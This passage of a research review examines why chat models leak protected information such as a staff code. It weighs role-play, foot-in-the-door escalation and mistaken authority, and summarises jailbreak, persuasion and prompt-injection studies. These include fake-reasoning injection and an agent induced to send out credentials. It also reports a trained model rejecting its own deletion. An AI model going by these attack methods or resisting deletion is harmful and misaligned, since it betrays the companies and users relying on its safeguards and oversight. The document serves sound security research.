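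The model also keeps its knowledge of the world during role-play. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five generic people of past eras. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell true statements from false ones. They then applied it to falsehoods the character would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an ether, and to falsehoods on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

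With only a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B took on the character's identity in every test. The probe scored the character's mistaken beliefs a little higher than other false statements but far below true ones. Fine-tuning the model on 300 examples of a character's answers made the performance more convincing but raised the probe's scores for the character's mistaken beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones.

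Sturgeon and colleagues also wrote a mistaken belief into the fine-tuned model's side of the conversation, then told the model that many experts disagreed. It stood by the belief only 14.2% of the time, and often withdrew it while still speaking as the character. The model stood by 64.9% of the true claims from the character's era, so a general tendency to back down doesn't explain the result.

More intensive training had deeper effects. A method designed to instil a character raised the rate at which Llama defended the mistaken beliefs to 62.3%. Training on narrowly harmful material, which can make a model broadly malicious, moved related falsehoods 0.28 along the probe's scale. A customer in a chat window cannot train the model, so assigning it a persona has only a shallow effect. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may measure plausibility more than belief, but the behaviour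 under challenge is consistent with the probe's results.

### Why a secret could still get out

The clerk may keep much of the Assistant, and nearly all of its knowledge, without keeping its discretion. Danilov and colleagues found offers of help, reassurance and sympathy in their personas, but not discretion. A clerk who has these traits and no loyalty to the company may reveal more than a surly one.

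Retaining knowledge while in character can make matters worse for the company, since the model can then give the real code, whereas a model that lost track of the facts might invent a harmless one. The study of historical beliefs supports this only by analogy, because recognising that a statement is true is different from obeying an instruction to withhold it.

A modest share of the clerk is also enough to cause a leak. With the earlier numbers, a weight of 0.8 for the adviser and 0.2 for the clerk gives a disclosure rate of nearly 13%, which a company would find unacceptable.

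The tendency to refuse might also persist in the model without affecting its reply. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found a direction in activations that corresponds to a compliant persona and added it at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B. This cut the model's refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. Strengthening the model's refusal direction at an earlier layer didn't restore the refusals, but strengthening it at two later layers raised the rate to 65.5%. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still identifies requests it should refuse, but that the persona keeps this from affecting what it writes.

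Zhong and Li restored refusals to 96.8% by removing the persona direction, but they removed it at the same layer where they had added it, which largely undoes the intervention. Removing it two layers later restored refusals to 85.9%, which is better evidence that the direction caused the drop in refusals. The intervention was also crude, since they classed 56% of the steered replies as degenerate, a category that includes incoherent text. Steering had a smaller effect on a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, where refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

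The compliant direction was nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis in both models. If that holds for real role-play, a model could become much more compliant while hardly moving away from the Assistant, and a measurement along the axis would miss the change. However, Zhong and Li produced the compliance by changing activations rather than by using role-play prompts. They also studied dangerous requests, and a model may represent refusing those differently from refusing to reveal a staff code that a company has told it to protect.

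*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a similar conflict within a single reply. Steering made the model start with a refusal, but the model kept rebuilding the persona from the context as it wrote, which pulled the rest of the reply back toward the harmful answer. Strengthening refusal alone left 38.0% of the role-play attacks successful, suppressing the persona alone left 79.5%, and doing both left 17.5%. The internal directions for persona and refusal tended to oppose each other in three models with unusual designs, but pointed largely the same way in two transformers, the type behind most chatbots. The combined method may therefore not carry over to transformers.

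### Refusing in character

The clerk's character and the company's rule conflict only over whether the reply includes the code. The model can drop the clerk and decline as the adviser, but this ends the role-play. It can also have the clerk grumble and withhold the code, which would satisfy both the user and the company. Role adherence therefore leads to a leak only if the model treats disclosure as more natural for the clerk than withholding the code.

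Role-play could plausibly make a model more likely to disclose protected information. Models learn to refuse mostly as the Assistant, in the Assistant's polite phrases. If refusal is tied to that voice, a model playing another character has to break character to refuse, which the scene discourages. The user's description also makes disclosure the expected next event. For example, a story about a careless employee usually goes on to show the consequences of the carelessness, such as a leak.

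Developers want characters who can respect a limit without losing their personality. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a method for testing whether models keep to a specified character, includes a game villain who must stay menacing and never admit that it is a game, but must de-escalate at once if the player signals real distress. Turning into a helpful assistant and ignoring the signal both count as failures. This example shows that it is possible to specify a character with a firm exception, though getting a model to follow the specification is harder.

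Some evidence suggests that models can stay in a role without doing everything it calls for. The historical figures in the study by Sturgeon and colleagues often dropped a claim while staying in character. In the jailbreak tests by Lu and colleagues, models steered toward the Assistant usually offered something harmless and seldom refused outright. For example, Llama, playing an eco-extremist, recommended boycotts and reports to regulators. Neither case involved a secret, and the second required access to the model's activations, but both show that a model can do something other than obey the character or abandon it.

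Role adherence can also protect information. A persona such as Aegis, the proud laboratory guard, has its own reason to refuse, so staying in character requires keeping the secret. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models with assigned personas answered more unsafe questions than models without them, but also refused more harmless ones, especially requests for information about public or fictional people. The gap on unsafe questions narrowed over long conversations.

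It is unclear how much a persona's effect on refusals depends on the character's traits. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) repeated classic psychology experiments on language models, including one in which participants divide rewards between two groups. Both personas it tested sharply reduced refusals compared with no persona. Since both included personality traits, the experiments could not show whether the traits mattered or whether any persona would have had the same effect. The paper suggests testing a persona that has only a name.

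The same idea would make a good test of whether role adherence causes models to leak secrets. An experimenter could give a model a code to protect and ask for it in the same words under four conditions: no persona, a bare name, a discreet clerk and a careless clerk. If role adherence is the cause, the careless clerk should disclose most, and the discreet clerk should disclose no more than the model with no persona. If all three personas raise disclosure equally, the character's attitude doesn't matter and something else about the request is responsible, perhaps only that it distracts the model from its instructions. Lu, Danilov, Sturgeon, Zhong and their colleagues didn't give their models a secret to keep, so the case that role adherence causes leaks still rests on analogy.

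Role adherence explains least when the user does not change the model's character. If a user claims to be the regional manager, the model is still playing the adviser. The formula represents a successful claim only as an increase in the adviser's chance of disclosing, and does not explain what caused the increase. Kevin Liu's plain request to Bing Chat raises the same problem because it involved no character.

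## Self-perception as an explanation

The self-perception explanation concerns what a model has already said in the conversation, whereas role adherence concerns the character it is playing. The explanation comes from self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem set out in 1967. Bem proposed that people often work out their own attitudes as an observer would, by looking at their behaviour. A man who notices that he always volunteers to cook may conclude that he enjoys cooking, and that belief may lead him to volunteer again.

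### Small requests before large ones

Psychologists have used the theory to explain the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone makes a small request before a large one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the classic experiments in 1966, a year before Bem's paper. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first experiment. The large request was to let a team of researchers into the home for two hours to list all the household products. Freedman and Fraser randomly divided 156 housewives into four groups. One group answered a few questions about household soap and received the large request three days later. Another agreed to answer the questions but never had to. In a third group, the experimenter only introduced the project. The fourth had no contact before the large request.

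More than half (52.8%) of the women who had answered the questions agreed to the visit, compared with 33.3% of those who had only agreed to answer, 27.8% of those who had heard about the project and 22.2% of those with no earlier contact. Answering the questions made a much larger difference than agreeing to answer them. Each group had fewer than 40 women, so the last three percentages differ by only a few people.

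In a second experiment, which Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025) recall in *Foot-In-The-Door*, people who had first displayed a small road safety sign were much more willing to put up a large one. Freedman and Fraser suggested that the small favour might create a sense of obligation or get people interested in the topic. They also suggested that it might take away an excuse, since someone who has just answered a survey can no longer say that she never does that sort of thing. This last reason is the closest to Bem's theory.

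The main rival to Bem's theory is Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their actions and beliefs conflict, and may change the belief to relieve it. In one experiment, 71 participants did boring tasks, and some then had to tell another person that the tasks were fun. On a scale from −5 to +5, the average rating of the tasks was 1.35 among those paid one dollar to say this, −0.05 among those paid twenty dollars, and −0.45 in a control group who told no lie.

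Festinger argued that one dollar was too little to justify the lie, so the participants relieved their discomfort by deciding that the tasks had been enjoyable. Bem's theory predicts the same ratings without assuming any discomfort. In his account, a person who hears himself praise a task for one dollar concludes that he must have liked it, whereas twenty dollars is reason enough to praise a task he disliked.

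Bem's version is easier to apply to a language model because it requires only a record of behaviour and an inference from it, not evidence that the model feels uncomfortable.

Dong and colleagues tried to reproduce both experiments with simulated people run by Llama 3 70B. In a basic version, 8.3% accepted the home visit after answering the questions, compared with 2.8% of those with no earlier contact. Adding a module in which the simulated people reflected on their own personality and behaviour raised these figures to 33.3% and 8.8%. Self-perception theory would predict this increase, but a module for imagining past and future events had nearly as large an effect. The dissonance experiment failed until they rewrote the instructions to say, among other things, that an activity was worth doing only if it was meaningful or suitably paid. These results therefore show little about what the model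 would do without such prompting.

### From people to transcripts

Suppose a user asks the travel company's assistant to play the bored clerk. Before asking for the staff code, the user asks how the clerk's day is going, what he thinks of head office and which company rules he finds silly. The answers are harmless, but by the time the user asks for the code, the conversation contains several replies, all labelled as the model's own, in which the speaker dismisses company rules.

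According to the self-perception account, the model treats these replies as evidence of what kind of speaker it is, and gives the code because that is consistent with being that kind of speaker. The account also covers conversations with no persona. For example, an adviser who has confirmed that staff discounts exist and explained how employees use them has a record of talking openly about them.

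Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Foot In The Door*, brought Bem's theory into jailbreak research. They argue that a harmful question creates a conflict between answering and the model's view of itself as helpful, honest and harmless, and that role-play resolves it by "changing self-perception". A model playing DAN, the unrestricted persona, has no harmless self-image to contradict, and a model playing a detective has a legitimate reason to discuss crime.

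Bem's theory concerns conclusions that people draw from their own actions. A user who assigns a persona tells the model what it is supposed to be before it has done anything in the role. The theory therefore applies only loosely to the request to play the clerk, and better fits the answers the model has already given as him.

### Two studies of gradual requests

Wang and colleagues also built an automated attack based on the foot-in-the-door principle. If the model refused a question, a program split it into smaller requests and asked them in order, keeping each accepted answer in the conversation. In the version they tested, the smaller requests built up a work of fiction whose plot contained the harmful answer. They tested eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, on 60 harmful questions about subjects such as fraud, hacking and violence. The models had no system prompt and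 no secret to protect.

When asked directly, the models gave harmful answers to 0% to 15% of the questions. The gradual method succeeded on 65.0% to 98.3% of them, averaging 83.9%. Two existing automated attacks, which repeatedly rewrite a prompt to find a version that works, failed on every question with both Claude models. The gradual method succeeded on 68.3% with Claude 2.1 and 83.3% with the smaller Claude Instant.

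The method clearly worked on these models, but the experiment doesn't show that self-perception was the reason. The direct question got one attempt, while the gradual method allowed repeated splitting and rephrasing after refusals. Wang and colleagues found that more rounds of splitting raised the success rate, but more rounds also meant more attempts. They also found that establishing a background or a villain first worked better than going straight to the plot, but either self-perception or the fiction itself could explain this.

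Weng and colleagues tested a similar idea on seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, again with harmful questions and no secret. Their program wrote 12 requests that progressed from harmless to fully harmful. If the model refused a request, the program inserted an easier one before it. If an earlier answer had been too cautious, the program pointed this out and asked the model to revise it. The method succeeded on an average of 94% of the 100 questions in JailbreakBench and 91% of the 80 in HarmBench, compared with 59% and 55% for the best competing multi-turn method. The results for GPT-4o are less certain, because the paper's table gives 88% and 84% while its text gives 93% and 90%.

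The program deleted each refused request from the conversation, so the model continued from a record in which it had always cooperated. Someone who controls the conversation history through an API can do this, but a customer typing into the travel company's chat window usually can't, so the adviser's earlier refusals stay in the conversation.

Weng and colleagues rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The average rose from 2.32 at the first step to 4.23 at the twelfth, which they take as a sign that the model's safety training weakens during the conversation. But the requests also became more harmful at each step, so the average would have risen even if the model had not become more willing to comply.

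### Commitment and authority

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *Call Me A Jerk*. They tested seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the paper. They asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug, both of which it often refuses to do. Each prompt that used a principle had a matched control that didn't. They ran 1,000 conversations in each of 28 conditions, and another model judged whether each reply complied. Overall, the principles raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%.

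The commitment condition used the foot-in-the-door technique. The user first asked for a gentler insult or the synthesis of a harmless substance, and then made the real request. Compliance rose from 18.8% to 100% for the insult and from 0.7% to 100% for the drug. In the authority condition, the user said that a famous AI expert had promised the model would help. In the control, the promise came from someone who knew nothing about AI. Citing the expert instead raised compliance from 31.9% to 72.4% for the insult and from 4.7% to 95.2% for the drug.

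The authority condition is evidence against self-perception as a general explanation of why models comply. The model had said nothing earlier and had no character to play, yet a claim about a third person made it much more compliant. For the insult, the claim raised compliance by about 40 percentage points, half the increase in the commitment condition. For the drug request, it raised compliance by about 90 points, close to the 99-point increase in the commitment condition.

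GPT-4o mini is an old and small model. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, some versions of the requests always succeeded in the control condition and others never succeeded in either condition. Among the remaining versions, the principles raised compliance only from 23% to 33%.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which can reason before they answer. They ran 126,000 conversations about six regulated substances. The principles raised compliance, which included partial answers, from 35.3% to 51.3%. Commitment still had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%, while authority raised it from 25% to 35%.

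The authority result is not a straightforward replication because the new version had the model imagine being a chemistry student who was asked the question by either a famous scientist or a stranger. This made the authority figure part of a fictional scene, rather than someone who had supposedly vouched for the model. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles because the wording of each prompt affects its success.

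The control for the commitment condition was the direct question with no earlier exchange, so the 36-point increase could come from the model's first answer, the user's first question, or having any conversation beforehand.

### A harmless answer can have the opposite effect

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, included an earlier harmless exchange as a control. Jordan mainly studied the reverse technique, in which someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then asks for less. The study tested nine models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The target was always a request for a single negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which one best fits some allegation.

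In one condition, the model first answered a neutral factual question on the same topic. This lowered compliance with the later request in all nine models, by 17.8 percentage points on average. Opus 5's compliance rate fell from 29.3% when asked directly to 10.8% after the factual question, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 58.8% to 41.0%.

If any cooperative answer led a model to see itself as cooperative, these rates should have risen. They could still fit a narrower form of self-perception, in which a model that has just given a neutral, factual answer stays consistent with it by not picking an institution to criticise. The results for GPT-5 mini suggest that the kind of answer matters. According to Jordan, the commitment condition of the 2026 persuasion study raised the share of requests this model didn't refuse from 32.7% to 65.8%. In Jordan's experiment, the neutral question cut its compliance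 from 46.0% to 11.5%. The requests and scoring differed, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no reason to expect that small talk alone will loosen a model's restrictions. The question about the clerk's day probably matters less than the one about silly rules.

Refusals have mixed effects too. On the self-perception account, a model that has just refused a request should be more likely to refuse the next one. Five of the nine models did refuse more often after turning down an extreme request on an unrelated topic, but compliance rose by 16.8 points for Opus 5 and 10.7 points for Opus 4.5. Jordan suggests that these models may treat a modest request as reasonable by comparison with an extreme one. A simple rule that models act consistently with their earlier behaviour doesn't predict these opposite effects.

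### An inferred attitude or a consistent text

A model may simply be continuing a text in a way that fits what came before. If a conversation contains three answers of a certain kind, a fourth is likely, because conversations in the training text are usually consistent. This explanation does not require the model to conclude anything about what sort of speaker it is. Meincke and colleagues lean towards it, suggesting that training text contains many examples of people following through on commitments and that the model learned this pattern along with the language.

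One way to test the difference is to keep the words of the earlier answers and change who said them. An experimenter could measure how often a model discloses a secret in four conditions:

- D: the user asks for the secret directly.
- Q: the user makes the same small requests first, but neutral acknowledgements replace the model's answers.
- O: the small requests and the answers are both present, but the answers belong to another speaker, such as a second assistant.
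- S: the same answers appear as the model's own.

The total effect of the gradual approach is then

S − D = (Q − D) + (O − Q) + (S − O).

The terms on the right measure the effect of the user's requests, the extra effect of having the answers in the text, and the extra effect of the model having given them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the disclosure rates are 5% for D, 15% for Q, 30% for O and 50% for S. Of the 45-point increase, 10 points come from the requests, 15 from the text of the answers and 20 from their attribution to the model. The self-perception account holds only if the last term is clearly above zero, because if the answers work just as well when attributed to another speaker, the model's view of itself does not explain the increase.

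Deleting the whole earlier exchange wouldn't show which explanation is right. Unless an application stores memories, a model has no access to anything outside its context, so its disclosure rate would return to D under either explanation. In people, the effect can persist after the exchange ends, as the housewives were still more compliant three days after the soap survey.

Wang, Weng, Meincke and their colleagues all presented the earlier answers as the model's own, so their experiments estimate the total effect and not its parts. Weng and colleagues also tested something close to the reverse of condition O. They took conversations in which one model had complied and presented them to other models as if they had given the answers themselves. Conversations from Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 76% of questions with Mistral 7B and 70% with GPT-4o mini. Jordan says the commitment condition in the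 persuasion study was scripted similarly, with the earlier compliance written into the conversation. The effect therefore doesn't require a model to have produced the earlier answers itself. This is compatible with self-perception, because the label is the only evidence a model has about which words were its own, but it's equally compatible with the model continuing a consistent text.

Weng and colleagues also removed parts of the conversation. Keeping only the last few steps worked well, and much better than keeping the first few and then jumping to the final request. The later answers were both the most similar to the final request and the strongest evidence of a harmful speaker, so this result also fits both explanations. Because each step included both the user's request and the model's answer, their separate effects are unknown.

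Even a large difference between S and O would not prove that the model had inferred an attitude. A model trained on novels and plays could keep its own lines consistent because speakers in those texts tend to be consistent. Based on the difference between one dollar and twenty, Bem's theory predicts that the clerk's early answers will have less influence if there was an obvious outside reason for them, such as a developer's order to agree with everything the user said. If the model merely continues the text, the reason shouldn't matter much.

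Meincke and colleagues cite an experiment of this type, *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr and colleagues, 2025). It found that GPT-4o changed its stated beliefs to fit its earlier behaviour, and that free choice affected how much they changed. This favours something like self-perception over simple repetition. But in human writing, many people defend opinions they chose and disown those they had to express, so a model that imitates such writing well enough could produce the same result.

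Research on training supports the second step of Bem's theory, in which a view of oneself shapes behaviour. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models to hold different views of what they are, for example that a model is its parameters, or one running instance. A model trained to identify with its parameters rejected their deletion 45 percentage points more often than the original model, although the training had never demonstrated such rejections. The models often became more willing to accept changes to whatever they didn't identify with. A self-description can therefore guide a model's behaviour in new situations. However, these models acquired their self-descriptions through training, and a few replies in a chat may not have the same effect.

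### Where the predictions differ from role adherence

Both explanations predict that a gradual approach with a persona will increase disclosure. They differ more in other cases:

| Conversation | Role adherence | Self-perception |
|---|---|---|
| One message asks the model to play the careless clerk and give the code. | Disclosure rises at once. | Little change, because the clerk has not done anything yet. |
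| The clerk gives several harmless but careless answers before the user asks for the code. | Disclosure rises with each sign of the clerk, whoever wrote it. | Disclosure rises mainly because of the clerk's own answers. |
| The adviser gives away several small details, with no persona. | Little change, because the character is the same. | Disclosure rises. |

The persona experiments by Lu and colleagues favour role adherence in the first case. Their models answered far more harmful questions with a persona than without one, even without earlier answers to build on. A defender of self-perception could argue that a model writes one token at a time, so its first words in character influence the rest of its reply. The two explanations are therefore almost impossible to tell apart within a single reply.

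The commitment experiments resemble the third case. The user assigned no persona, yet compliance rose sharply after an easier request. Role adherence can explain this only if the answer to that request counts as evidence for a more permissive character, which increases that character's weight in the weighted-characters formula. The researchers would have inferred this character from the result.

In the second case, an experimenter could have the user describe the clerk's careless remarks instead of letting the model make them. Role adherence predicts that a description of equal length and detail would work about as well as the model's own remarks, while self-perception predicts that it would work less well.

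A test with secrets would also need a control conversation of the same length on an unrelated topic, because models can drift from their instructions in any long conversation. There is little direct evidence on secrets so far. In the 363-model audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, gradual commitment produced only one first disclosure.

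## Mistaken authority as an explanation

If the travel assistant gives the staff code to a user whose first message claims that he is the regional manager, the simplest explanation is that the assistant has misjudged what he is entitled to know. Role adherence and self-perception do not readily explain the disclosure.

A model can overestimate the authority of a user's message in two ways. It can treat text as having a higher message role than it does, for example by reading a paragraph the user typed as part of the company's system prompt. It can also recognise that the message is from the user but believe what he claims about himself.

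For the first error, the marker before the message shows the correct answer, but nothing comparable shows whether a user is a manager. If an honest manager and an impostor send the same words, the model receives the same tokens, so without outside evidence it can protect the code from impostors only by refusing honest managers just as often.

### Measuring whose text the model takes it to be

*Control Illusion* (2025) put contradictory formatting instructions in the system and user messages, and found that models did not reliably follow the system message. The model may fail to represent which instruction came from the system, or it may represent the source and follow the user anyway. The output looks the same in both cases. Ye and colleagues call the first failure role confusion, and looked for it in the models' activations.

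They used probes, simple classifiers like those Sturgeon and colleagues trained to tell true statements from false ones. A probe for message roles is harder to train properly because, in ordinary conversations, text with the user label also looks like something a user would write. A probe trained on these conversations could learn to recognise questions and requests instead of the label.

To avoid this, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and made five copies of each. They labelled the copies as system, user, assistant, tool and private reasoning, which is the text that some models write for themselves before they answer. The words were identical in all five copies, so the probe could learn only what the label did to the activations. For a token with activations h, the probe estimates the probability of each role. The probability of the user role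 is the token's Userness:

Userness = P(user | h).

Systemness and CoTness are the same measure for the system role and for private reasoning, also called chain of thought.

### Style outweighs the label

The first test was a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's messages averaged 3% and the model's answers 5%. The probe's training data contained no conversations, so this result was good evidence that the probe measured something real about roles.

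Ye and colleagues then removed every label. The reasoning still averaged 83% CoTness, even though the probe had learned only the effect of labels. When they labelled the entire conversation as the user's, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness. The model apparently represents text labelled as reasoning and text that sounds like reasoning in much the same way, with the sound of the text having more influence than the label when the two conflict.

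The pattern held across four open models and 200 conversations. Messages from real users averaged 84% to nearly 100% Userness with the correct label, and still averaged 76% to 88% with a tool label. The tool label had even less effect on text in the style of the model's own answers, with 85% to 98% of the probability still on the assistant role.

This last result complicates the self-perception test in which a model's earlier answers are attributed to another speaker. If the answers keep the model's usual style, the model may still treat them as its own, and the test would underestimate the effect of having given them.

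The system role, which matters most for the travel company's secret, depended on a different cue, position in the context. In gpt-oss-20b, text at the start of the context had close to 100% Systemness even without a label, and Systemness fell steadily after that. When Ye and colleagues placed a correctly labelled system prompt 100 tokens into the context, its Systemness was only about 5%.

If other models behave like this, a confidentiality rule near the end of a long system prompt may hardly register as the company's. A customer would also have trouble passing off a message as the company's, because anything he types comes after the system prompt. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) suggests that imitation still has some effect. To detect injections, it adapted the probes to measure the Systemness of untrusted passages in user messages. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect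 detection, scores for a Qwen and a Gemma model ranged from 0.631 to 0.822. The paper treats this part as exploratory.

Labels still influence what models do. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Estévez (2025) placed the same malicious text under three labels and ran each version 100 times with GPT-4o mini. The text was meant to make the model send out information from the conversation. It succeeded 52% of the time as a user message, 86% as a system message and 92% as an assistant message. With 100 runs each, the difference between the last two rates could be due to chance, but both are clearly higher than the first. Because the wording was identical, a model that relied on style alone would have given similar results under all three labels.

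### From confusion to compliance

A misread label matters for security only if it changes what the model does. Ye and colleagues tested this with an attack that puts fake reasoning, written in the model's own style, in a user message or web page. They ran it on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. The models complied with at most 4% of these requests when asked directly, and with about 60% on average under the attack.

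The quality of the invented reasoning made little difference. Absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. A model weighing a stranger's argument should have rejected the absurd ones more often.

Style made a large difference. When another model reworded the invented reasoning in plainer language but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the average CoTness of the text fell from 79% to 29%, and most of the probability moved to the user role, where the text belonged. Ye and colleagues also grouped 626 attempts by CoTness. Attempts in the lowest group succeeded 9% of the time, and those in the highest group succeeded 90% of the time.

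A second experiment more closely resembled the theft of a secret. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page with a file of simulated credentials in its workspace. The page contained a hidden command to send the file to an outside address. Ye and colleagues kept the command the same but surrounded it with 212 different framings, some of which stated that the text came from the user, a tool or the assistant. In 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

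The framings that named the user as the source might have been more persuasive for some other reason. To check this, Ye and colleagues fitted a model with both Userness and the stated source:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if the framing names the user) − 0.64 (if it names a tool).

A rise of 10 percentage points in Userness multiplies the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8, when the stated source is held fixed. At the same Userness, naming the user as the source multiplies the odds by e^0.84, or about 2.3. The stated source therefore had some effect that the probe did not capture.

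These experiments show convincingly that changing the text changes both the probe's reading and the rate of success, but they give weaker evidence that what the probe measures affects success. A reworded passage differs from the original in many ways, and any of them could affect compliance independently of the model's representation of who is speaking. A stronger test would keep the text fixed and change the activations along the Userness direction, as Lu and colleagues did with the Assistant Axis.

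The models are also no longer the newest. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) report in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, last updated in June 2026, that the leading closed models now mostly resist the invented-reasoning attack. They think these models have learned to discount reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, which would still mean judging it by style. They also report that, even without an attacker, Claude sometimes writes text that sounds like a user's command and later acts on it as if the user had given it.

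### Claims that the model cannot check

A user who falsely claims to be the regional manager can succeed even when the model correctly represents the message as coming from a user. In persuasion experiments by Meincke and colleagues, for example, an expert's unverified endorsement made a model more compliant, although the experiments involved no secret.

*ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) tests how models handle requests for confidential records. Models answered questions about the salaries, ages, marital status and other details of employees at a fictional company with a staff of 45,233. Each prompt contained the record of the employee in question and the records of five others. It also stated that users may see all their own data, but may see someone else's only if they work in human resources or supervise that person. The model had to give either the requested detail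 or a fixed refusal sentence.

Seven models answered three sets of 3,500 questions. One group of questions came from supervisors, who were entitled to the answer, and another came from users who lied about who they were. The table gives the percentage of correct responses. A correct response is disclosure in the first two columns and refusal in the last two.

| Model | All authorised requests | Requests from supervisors | All unauthorised requests | False identity |
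|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.9 | 59.3 | 57.6 | 44.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.3 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 50.7 |
| Grok-2 | 95.5 | 80.7 | 65.5 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.5 | 94.4 | 24.1 | 45.3 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 94.6 | 90.0 | 34.5 | 13.6 |
| Phi-4 | 84.3 | 66.1 | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.1 | 82.3 | 10.1 | 3.7 |

The third column shows that models often failed even when no false identity was used. Llama 3.3 refused only 24.1% of unauthorised requests while answering nearly all authorised ones, so it seems to have given out whatever it found in the records. This is a failure to apply the access rule rather than a mistake about who is asking. Some failures were not leaks, because the test also marked invented or badly formatted answers as wrong. These made up most of GPT-4o mini's failures.

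Models did not consistently do worse when the user claimed a false identity. Four did worse on these questions than on unauthorised requests in general, and three did better. The false claims also imitated the layout of the system prompt, a more trusted source, so a model that gave in could have believed the claim about the user or mistaken the text for part of the system prompt.

The supervisor questions show how suspicion can block legitimate users. All of these questions came from users entitled to the information, but GPT-4o answered only 59.3% correctly. Together with its results on false identities, this suggests that GPT-4o could not be made safer just by making it more or less willing to accept claims of authority.

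All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025. Training can improve such results. *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned small models, which then often followed the same kind of access rules better than commercial models of similar size.

### What a trusting model gives away

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, examined what happens when a model does trust whoever is asking. In 19 scenarios set in a company, on a deep-sea expedition and in a colony on Mars, one agent, the custodian, held protected information, and a second agent made requests of the custodian. They set the custodian's trust at three levels. At the lowest, its prompt said that it did not trust the other agent at all, and at the highest, that it trusted the agent very much.

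A conversation counted as over-exposure if the custodian revealed more than the task required. Across 1,488 conversations, more trust generally meant more disclosure. In the main set-up, the over-exposure rate between the lowest and highest trust levels rose from 5% to 41% for a GPT model, from 12% to 50% for DeepSeek, from 13% to 56% for Qwen and from 5% to 71% for Llama 3 8B.

Part of this increase may be built into the design. According to Xu and colleagues, the trust level also adjusted how strictly the custodian refused and how much detail it gave. Some of the disclosures were also arguably sensible. In one scenario, the company's warehouse is on fire and a trusted employee needs the password to help save the gold.

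The custodian's own prompt, a legitimate source of instructions, also specified whom to trust. The study therefore supports the claim that trust leads to disclosure, but it doesn't show that a stranger can create that trust by claiming to be a manager.

Two scenarios came closer to this by having the second agent pass on a false order from the custodian's superior. Over-exposure was only 20% in these impersonation scenarios, compared with 41% in scenarios with emergencies or unexpected requests. Xu and colleagues think the deception was easier to detect because it was so open. However, the false orders were to change a code, not to reveal one, so the custodian had less reason to disclose anything.

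### How much of persona framing this explains

A model asked to play the bored clerk can disclose the staff code without making either error about authority. It can correctly represent the message as coming from a user, and that user as having no right to the code, yet still disclose it because doing so fits the character. Role adherence is a better description of this than role confusion.

Ye and colleagues limit their account to text that impersonates a more privileged source, and leave open whether it applies to other attacks.

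One of the scenarios from Xu and colleagues suggests that fiction can elicit protected information independently of trust. The custodian knew a real warehouse password and played a murder mystery character who had a different one. The other agent used the game to try to get the real password. In the main set-up, DeepSeek over-exposed information in every conversation at all three levels of trust, and the GPT model never did. But the study averaged only about four conversations for each combination of scenario, trust level, model and software, and DeepSeek's rate rose with trust under one of the two other software frameworks. The scenario is therefore little more than a reason to investigate further.

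Some framings fall between playing a character and claiming authority. A user who announces a maintenance mode may write in the style of a system message, and the model could mistake the announcement for one. A user who claims to be the developer, as Marvin von Hagen did with Bing Chat, names both a person and a source of instructions. Such a claim might raise Systemness, since a plain statement of source raised Userness in the agent experiment. This is an inference, because the experiment tested whether text from a web page could pass for a user's command. A customer in a chat window already has a user's authority, so to get the code by role confusion, he would have to pass for the company or the model itself.

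There may also be a more gradual connection. Ye and colleagues suggest that the tone of any text in the context could affect the persona a model adopts, even when the text has no authority to change it. For example, an enthusiastic product page might make a shopping agent more enthusiastic. They present this as an idea for research and say that almost nobody has studied it.

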